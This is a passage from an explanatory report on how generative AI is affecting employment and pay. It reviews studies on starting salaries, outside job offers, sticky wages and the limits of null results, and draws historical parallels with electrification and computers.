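Revelio's starting salaries are also estimates. A statistical model predicts each one from details such as the job title, employer and location. Frank and colleagues, who used the same firm's salary data, could not check the predictions against actual earnings. Advertised pay, which doesn't depend on that model, also fell. That is reassuring, but advertisements show only what employers offered.

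That may partly explain why the payroll team finds no pattern in young people's starting pay. ADP's figures show what employers paid in every industry, but the team compared broad groups of occupations without separating out each firm's own pay trend. The two studies agree better on people already in work, since slower pay growth for people who stay in exposed jobs would be expected if median pay in those jobs were slipping.

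### Fewer outside offers

Azar and colleagues think pay has fallen partly because exposed workers have fewer other jobs to move to. People often get a raise by moving to another employer, or by threatening to. The share of workers moving straight to a new job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, a difference equal to more than a quarter of the earlier rate. Moves into lasting unemployment or out of work altogether did not increase significantly.

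Departures have also become less sensitive to pay. Let η be the percentage change in departures when an employer pays 1 percent more. In a standard model of employers' power over wages, the gap between what a worker brings in and what the worker earns, as a share of earnings, is

ν = 1 / (2 × |η|)

In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, the gap between what workers bring in for their employer and what they are paid rose from 9.7 percent of pay before ChatGPT's release to 17 percent after it. With the earlier gap, a worker who brings in $100,000 would earn about $91,200. With the later one, the same worker would earn about $85,500, or 6 percent less.

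Azar and colleagues present this as an illustration, since the model leaves out bargaining and much else. The model shows how pay could fall in a job whose tasks AI hardly affects, if other employers stopped hiring for it. But a hiring slump caused by interest rates would weaken workers' position in the same way.

### Higher pay in exposed industries

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) find gains, whereas Azar and colleagues find losses. Johnston and Makridis use official records covering nearly all American employers to compare the same industry across states. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff in Texas than in Oklahoma, so AI could affect it more in one state than in the other. They control for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

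In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 3.9 percent more jobs and a 4.8 percent larger wage bill, which implies about 0.9 percent more pay per worker. In household survey data, hourly wages were 1.0 to 1.1 percent higher. Workers aged 22 to 30 gained 1.4 percent, more than older workers, and graduates gained about three times as much as people without degrees.

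Part of the estimated gain comes from people moving into better-paid occupations, since the estimate is much larger when Makridis and Johnston let people's occupations vary. Where AI can do tasks without human help, employment does not change significantly and total wages fall slightly, which suggests lower pay per worker.

They also calculate that workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Wages are about 60 percent of output, so a 4.8 percent rise in wages adds 2.9 cents for every dollar of original output, while output grew by 10 cents. They estimate that labour's share of output fell by five percentage points, but these figures give a fall of about three, from 60 to 57 percent. The working paper's abstract gives output growth of 7 percent, which would raise workers' share of each extra dollar to 41 cents if the wage bill were the same.

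The timing is the weakest part of the case that AI caused the gains in output and jobs. The gains began in 2021, which Makridis and Johnston attribute to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. But Copilot did not become generally available until June 2022, and few firms used any generative AI in 2021. Booms in particular states fit the dates at least as well, for instance if technology and finance jobs moved there during the pandemic.

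Work by Hartley and colleagues is sometimes cited as further evidence of rising pay, including by Frank and colleagues. The text of their 2025 working paper described a significant increase in median wages in exposed occupations. But *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, pointed out that the coefficients in the paper's tables were negative, which would mean lower wages. The main results in the July 2026 version cover job advertisements and job losses and no longer include a wage estimate, so the earlier claim is best set aside.

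One study from China is an outlier in the other direction. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) estimates that wages in 2023 were 17.5 percent lower in neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more AI exposure. A fall that large within a year is hard to believe, particularly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and the country had just ended its strict pandemic controls.

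### Pay growth at the Federal Reserve's scale

Scott Davis plotted wage growth since the fall of 2022 against AI exposure for 205 American occupations and found no relationship. Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) that before language models arrived, nominal wages grew faster for workers with more AI exposure and for workers in industries that advertised for more AI skills. Both advantages shrank markedly afterward. The lack of a relationship in Davis's data may therefore mean that exposed occupations have lost an earlier advantage in wage growth.

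Ahn and Carollo found that wages grew faster for job switchers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but more slowly for those in industries with high AI adoption.

Census Bureau hiring statistics suggest a modest loss in earnings for young people. Meng and Chen measured the earnings of new hires who stayed long enough to complete a full quarter. In industries exposed to AI, earnings grew about 3.7 percent less than elsewhere for those aged 22 to 24, and 1 percent less for those aged 35 to 44. The 2.7-point difference between the age groups has a standard error of 1.7, so it could be due to chance. Meng and Chen also warn that people who get and keep a job are a selected group.

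In another Dallas Fed article, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith say that Texas state records suggest AI automation has affected recent graduates' employment and earnings, but give no figures.

### Why employers might leave pay alone

Demand for a kind of work can fall without its pay falling, because employers rarely cut wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their results, citing research by Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska, and by Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski. Employers are also reluctant to lower the pay they offer new hires.

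Sticky wages make displacement worse because employers that might have lowered pay hire fewer people instead. Suppose a bank pays its 20 junior analysts $60,000 each. AI takes over part of the work, and hiring five more would now be worthwhile only at $54,000. The new analysts would then earn $6,000 less than colleagues doing the same job. Cutting everyone's pay to $54,000 would cause resentment and drive out the analysts with the best other job options. The bank therefore hires nobody, and its records show unchanged pay and fewer new hires.

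Stickiness applies to nominal salaries, however, and inflation gradually reduces what those salaries are worth. If prices and other people's pay rise by 3 percent a year, an employer that freezes salaries for three years cuts relative pay by 8.5 percent. Azar and colleagues' estimates are therefore consistent with the research on stickiness, since exposed jobs can fall behind when their advertised pay rises more slowly than that of other jobs.

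Institutions can delay changes in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out effects of AI on Danish earnings of more than 2 percent, but collective bargaining covers roughly 82 percent of Danish workers, according to Makridis and Johnston, compared with about 12 percent of American workers.

### Routine tasks and expert tasks

Another explanation is that AI pushes pay up in some jobs and down in others. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson refine the task model by noting that some of a job's tasks need more expertise than others, so the effect on pay depends on which tasks the technology removes.

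Automation can raise or lower pay in a job, depending on which tasks it takes over. A hypothetical bookkeeper spends half the week entering invoices and half resolving disputed accounts. If software enters the invoices, fewer people can do the remaining work, so the firm needs fewer bookkeepers and pays each one more. If software resolves the disputes instead, almost anyone can do the remaining work, so pay falls. The number of jobs can then grow, because more people qualify and each costs less to employ.

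Scott Davis applies the idea to age. Textbook knowledge is a new graduate's most expert skill but the routine part of an experienced colleague's job, so AI that supplies it should lower beginners' pay and raise their seniors'. This alone doesn't fit the payroll data, in which beginners have lost jobs, because removing expert tasks should also create more jobs for them. The argument fits better when applied to an occupation as a whole. If AI takes over an occupation's textbook tasks, the remaining work demands experience and beginners no longer qualify, so employment falls and average pay rises.

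### Telling the explanations apart

Each account predicts a different combination of pay and jobs.

| What happens | Pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls and pay can adjust | Falls | Falls |
| Demand falls and pay is sticky | Little change at first | Falls further |
| AI removes routine tasks | Rises | Falls |
| AI removes expert tasks | Falls | Rises |

The payroll results for young workers look most like the second row. But a mix of occupations from the last two rows would also produce flat average pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't rule that out.

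Sticky pay and offsetting effects should become easier to tell apart over time, because sticky pay should fall behind as prices rise, whereas offsetting effects could keep the average flat indefinitely. After three and a half years, starting pay for young hires in the ADP records still had no clear link with AI exposure, which is a long time for stickiness alone to keep pay from falling behind. Azar and colleagues' estimates for starting pay, by contrast, have become steadily more negative.

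Bonuses and freelancers' rates offer a second test because they are easy to change, so wage stickiness should not protect them. Studies of freelance platforms found clear losses of work but no clear fall in prices, which is some evidence that stickiness is not the whole explanation.

The most direct test is to sort occupations by the kind of task AI removes and see whether pay moves in opposite directions. Davis ran a version of this test, using the gap between experienced and entry-level pay to measure how much an occupation depends on experience. The median gap is 40 percent, and it exceeds 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no gap and about 0.2 points higher in the tenth of occupations with the largest gaps.

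Offsetting effects would produce these opposite signs, but the differences are small, and Davis's figures don't follow the same workers over time. Average pay would also grow faster in an occupation that stopped hiring beginners, especially where beginners earn much less than everyone else. Ruling this out would require tracking advertised pay for the same post at the same employer, along with the number of people hired into it.

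## What short-run data can say about long-run effects

The newest payroll records end in June 2026, three years and seven months after ChatGPT's release. Most studies of this period have found no effect of AI on overall employment, and several have found losses among young workers. Neither result is a forecast of long-run effects. Some of the studies that found no effect could have missed a substantial loss, which limits what they show even about the present.

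### What the null results can exclude

The size of the loss a study should detect depends on how much work AI has taken over so far. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports a quarterly survey of employed Americans. The survey asks people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as having saved no time. By this measure, AI saved 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period.

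If employers had turned every hour saved by generative AI in the spring of 2026 into job cuts, about 3.5 million American payroll jobs, or 2.2 percent, would have been lost. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether the household-survey studies would have detected cuts of that size. They re-estimated two comparisons with Current Population Survey data, one based on work by the Budget Lab at Yale and one on Chandar's, and found that both could have missed them.

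The Budget Lab comparison uses two figures. The benchmark, 0.36, is the fraction of an hour people save for each hour they spend with AI, or about 22 minutes. If employers cut jobs in step with the time saved, an occupation that spends 10 percent of its hours with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. The upper bound, 0.39, is the largest job loss per hour of AI use that the survey data cannot rule out, or about 3.9 percent of jobs in the same occupation. Because 0.39 is above 0.36, employers could have cut jobs fully in step with the time saved without the study detecting it. The corresponding figures for Chandar's comparison are 0.45 and 0.35.

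A simplified version has two groups of 1,000 workers.

| | More exposed group | Less exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent with AI | 15% | 2% |
| Working time saved, at 0.36 hours per hour of use | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Jobs lost if employers cut all the time saved | 54 | 7 |

Employment in the exposed group would fall behind by 4.7 percentage points. Meng and Chen estimate that exposed jobs grew about 1.3 percent more than the others, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. That interval includes a loss of 4.7 as well as a sizeable gain.

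The calculation assumes that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Nobody has good data on this, and across 22 broad groups of occupations Meng and Chen found that AI hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as the assumption implies. If the two groups in the example spent 10 and 5 percent of their time with AI, full conversion of the savings would open a gap of only 1.8 points, which the survey would be even less likely to detect. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing their results. One version of the Budget Lab comparison ruled out full conversion when they simulated the uncertainty with 499 random draws, but not with nearly two million. The result is therefore close, and failing to rule out full conversion is not evidence that the jobs have been lost.

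Unemployment figures are even less sensitive to a gradual loss of jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory, in their Anthropic report, estimate they could detect a gap in unemployment of about 1 percentage point between the most exposed workers and the unexposed. That is enough to detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But if exposed occupations lost 4 percent of their jobs evenly over 39 months, they would lose only about 0.1 percent a month. At the rates Meng and Chen assume, a quarter of those losses would put somebody into unemployment, and 45 percent of the unemployed would leave it each month, so the average spell would last a little over two months. The lost jobs would therefore add about 0.06 points to the group's unemployment rate at any one time.

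The Danish registers rule out more. Workplaces that encourage chatbots have about 35 more users per 100 workers than other workplaces, and users save about 3 percent of their time, so encouragement saves roughly 1 percent of all working time. The Danish estimates allow an extra loss of young workers' jobs of at most about 0.36 percent of staff. By Meng and Chen's arithmetic, employers can therefore have turned at most about a third of the time saved into fewer jobs for young workers. This assumes that older staff kept their jobs and that workers whose employers encourage chatbot use save as much time as other users. Cuts spread across all ages could still equal the time saved, because the Danish estimate of total hours has a margin of error of 2 percent.

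### What reaches every group

Even a more precise study would measure only the difference between more and less exposed occupations, and AI can also change employment in the less exposed comparison group. The invented cases below show changes in jobs per 100 workers in each group, compared with a world without AI.

| What happens | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Measured gap | All jobs |
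|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers move to less exposed jobs | −5 | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| Customers also spend what they save on other things | −5 | +8 | −13 | +3 |
| Displaced workers find no work and spend less | −5 | −3 | −2 | −8 |
| AI cuts every kind of job equally | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |

Total employment rises where the measured gap is largest, and one of its two largest falls occurs where the gap is zero. Massenkoff and McCrory accept that if unemployment rose in parallel for everyone, their method would not attribute the rise to AI. They think this is reasonable while there are still many tasks AI cannot do.

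In the first case, a move by four workers in a hundred could account for most of the gap in the payroll findings. Of every 100 young workers in 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 in the other three. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Suppose, at the extreme, that without AI the four extra workers in less exposed jobs would all have found exposed ones. The numbers would then have been 55 and 43, and the gap about 4 percent instead of 19. Those four workers might still be worse off, for instance if they had trained for the jobs they missed.

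Hampole and colleagues provide evidence of such effects from the years before generative AI. Inside firms that adopted AI, employment in the best-paid and most exposed occupations fell by about 3.5 percent relative to the least exposed. But once the team accounted for those firms' faster growth, the most exposed jobs gained slightly as a share of national employment. Food preparation jobs lost share, although AI could do very little of the work, because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. A study that treated these jobs as an unaffected comparison group would therefore have used the wrong baseline.

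New work is also hard to capture. Brookings points out that studies of this kind cover existing occupations, while earlier technologies created new ones that added to employment. The main payroll panel leaves out new firms, which Goldschlag expects to introduce a disproportionate share of the new products and services that AI makes possible.

Few economists have tried to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Ahn and Carollo estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without a boom or a slump. They separated each group's long-run rates of losing and finding jobs from the effects of the business cycle, then added the groups together. They estimate that by mid-2026 the natural rate had risen by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people, since language models arrived. A second method, based on how unevenly the chances of finding work are spread across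 workers, gives 0.1 to 0.15 points. Ahn and Carollo stress that the uncertainty is considerable. The estimate also depends on attributing the weaker hiring of exposed workers since 2022 to AI, so the rival explanations apply to it too. They see recent signs that hiring of these workers is recovering.

### How long earlier technologies took

Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but for about three decades American manufacturing gained little from them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year in those decades, and by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

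The delay came largely from the buildings. Owners had working plants designed for steam or water power, in which overhead shafts and belts drove the machines, and scrapping them was not profitable. Many used an electric motor to turn a section of the old shafting. In the 1920s, when power was cheaper and firms were investing heavily in new plants, they gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts and the strong walls that supported them, firms could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. An economist who studied electrification in 1910 would have measured the effect of adding motors to the older factories, before firms adopted these new layouts.

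Electricity was not the only cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded with stricter hiring standards, and staff turnover fell. David and Wright argue that the new plants also made mature, reliable, long-serving workers more valuable, because one mistake could disrupt a whole line. Electricity's effect on who got hired depended on the labour market at the time, and data from before 1914 could not have revealed that effect.

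Computers followed a similar course. Firms bought large numbers of personal computers in the 1980s, but according to SIEPR the measurable returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after they had also paid for business software, training and reorganisation.

Productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for one in Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. The AI was mostly older than chatbots, such as software that inspects products by camera. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use were 1.3 percent less productive at first, and they shed workers. About half of the loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Over the four years to 2021, however, employment grew by about 0.8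 percent at firms that used more AI, while it fell by 1.5 percent in manufacturing overall.

A study of only the first stage would have concluded that AI reduces employment, the opposite of what the whole period shows. The later growth somewhat overstates AI's benefits because it includes only businesses that survived the early losses. With generative AI, losses and growth could also come in a different order. Danish employers have so far mostly rearranged work, and employers have reason to keep their staff until they know what a tool can do.

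The longest record suggests that which workers lose can also change over time. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each American occupation, decade by decade from 1850. Until the 1960s, employment tended to grow in occupations whose mental tasks resembled new technologies, but afterward it tended to shrink. Within occupations, older workers generally lost more than younger ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in the payroll data. The difference may be that language models, unlike earlier machines, supply textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have. But employers may also have started with the easiest adjustment, not hiring, and experienced workers may lose out later. Three and a half years of data are consistent with both explanations.

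Even decades don't always settle the matter. Massenkoff and McCrory note that studies of industrial robots still reach opposing conclusions about employment.

### Data about weaker tools

Unlike electric motors, AI has improved too quickly for a study from one year to describe the next year's technology. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the freelance research covers 2023, and even the newest payroll data come from before these models went on sale.

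A gain of this kind can change employers' behaviour abruptly. Suppose a client has 100 projects that a freelancer would do for $1,000 each. The client tries AI on all of them, pays somebody $200 to check each result, and gives the projects it fails to a freelancer. Excluding the price of the AI, the costs are as follows.

| AI success rate | Checking | Freelancers redo the failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
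| 2.5% | $20,000 | $97,500 | $117,500 |
| 21% | $20,000 | $79,000 | $99,000 |
| 41.3% | $20,000 | $58,700 | $78,700 |

Without AI, the client would pay freelancers $100,000. At the 2025 success rate, using AI would cost the client more than it saves, so a study of this client would correctly find no effect on freelancers. At the best 2026 rate, the client spends 41 percent less on freelancers. The first year's data would not have predicted this drop, because the client had no reason to switch until the success rate passed 20 percent.

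The time-saving survey is a reason not to take this too far. Workers reported saving about a third of an hour for each hour of AI use in both late 2024 and the spring of 2026, even though the models improved greatly in between. Total time saved rose because people used AI more. However, the survey covers only working people and their own tasks, so it misses the hours a freelancer loses when an agent completes a whole project. Job losses could therefore exceed the time that workers report saving, and Meng and Chen do not treat their benchmark as a maximum.

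### Fewer beginners, fewer experts

A fall in junior hiring could have its largest effect long after it shows up in the payroll data. In the earlier example of a lasting one-fifth cut in recruitment, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by a fifth within four years. The number aged 35 to 44 would not change for 13 years, but would be a fifth lower after 23 years.

Even if employers foresee this, each has a reason not to keep training people, because a rival can hire the trained workers without having paid for the training. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo describe apprenticeship as an exchange in which beginners do routine work in return for training. If AI does the routine work, beginners have less to offer.

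Lambert and Schindler's formula for a junior's value to the firm shows what would have to happen for the exchange to survive. In the earlier invented example, a junior contributed $10,000 a year after pay and supervision and was worth $70,000. Suppose AI takes over the routine work and that contribution falls to −$5,000, meaning the junior costs more than they add. The junior's value then drops to $40,000. AI may also make experienced staff more productive and so more valuable, but a senior employee's value would have to rise from $100,000 to $160,000 to bring the junior's value back to $70,000.

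The key question is whether AI raises the value of experts by that much, and the evidence is mixed. Older workers have gained employment in some exposed occupations, which suggests that employers value them more, but their pay has risen only modestly.

The economist Enrique Ide argues that automating entry-level work can raise productivity now but slow growth later, because the next generation learns less on the job. AI might instead teach beginners faster, as it did in the call centre, but that helps only the people whom employers hire. If AI learns to do experts' work before the people not hired today would have become experts, there will be no shortage of experts. Those workers will then face a different and larger problem, because AI will be able to do expert work as well as entry-level work.

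### Early warning or forecast

One reason to treat the early losses as a warning is that AI use was still low. AI assisted about 6 percent of working hours in the spring of 2026, so even a large effect per hour of use would barely show up in national totals. Another is that the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure has kept widening as AI use has grown. Waiting is also risky because training programmes and unemployment insurance take years to change. As SIEPR puts it, a transformation over three years is a different policy problem from one over twenty.

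One argument against extrapolating from short-run data is the poor record of past forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of them had grown healthily. The government's own forecasts of occupational growth have been little better than extending past trends. Brookings adds that researchers study what the available data cover, which so far is mostly the demand for labour in existing occupations. It also warns that people who write about AI and jobs hold jobs exposed to AI, which may influence their conclusions.

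These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The present data justify a warning, because they show a reasonable chance that the losses will grow, but they don't show how fast, which a forecast would require. They are more informative about where employers adjust first, which is hiring, than about how many jobs will eventually be lost. The recent growth of the payroll gap is an unreliable basis for projection because part of it is mechanical: even a single lasting cut in recruitment makes the gap grow for about four years. The gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace would reach 40 percent in 2031.

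The gap should stop widening at about the end of 2026 if employers made one cut around the time of ChatGPT's release, or by 2028 if they made it during 2024, when the Swedish losses also began. Real occupations would adjust sooner. If the gap keeps growing well beyond those dates, its cause is still getting stronger, which neither a past rise in interest rates nor the end of a hiring boom would explain.

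### Records that would answer more

Goldschlag proposes eleven improvements to American statistics, most of which build on existing surveys and records. These five are the most relevant to the open questions.

| Proposal | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add occupation to the Census Bureau's hiring statistics | Hires and departures by occupation at nearly all employers | States would have to report occupations in a common form |
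| Link firms' survey answers about AI to those records | Whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people | Firms may define AI use differently |
| Match AI companies' business customers to Census records | Employment at firms that pay for AI | AI companies would have to share their data |
| Ask employers how many hires and layoffs result from AI | Direct counts, available monthly | Answers grow less reliable as firms reorganise |
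| Add AI questions to the Current Population Survey | Who uses AI, for what and how much | Too few young respondents in any one occupation |

Adding occupations to the Census Bureau's data would remove the main weakness of Tucker's study, which had to score whole industries instead of occupations. The bureau could get occupations from tax returns, where people state them, or from employers' unemployment insurance reports, where Washington State has begun to require them. Researchers could then follow narrow groups, such as accountants under 26, without relying on data from one payroll company's clients. Meng and Chen make the more modest request that regular employment studies also publish the hours people in each occupation spend using AI. Those figures would replace their assumption about how AI use rises with exposure.

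Linking the surveys could produce results soon, because the Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its fortnightly business survey since 2023. The survey covers about 1.2 million employers, and 10 to 15 percent respond, or up to 180,000 firms. Researchers could compare how many young people each firm hired before and after it first reported using AI. They would need to account for a change in the question's wording. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, instead of only in producing goods and services, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent.

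With linked records, researchers would still be comparing firms that chose AI with firms that did not. To separate the effect of AI from the reasons firms chose it, researchers would also need an accident of timing, like GitHub's contract reviews, or an AI company willing to offer discounts at random, as Chandar proposed.
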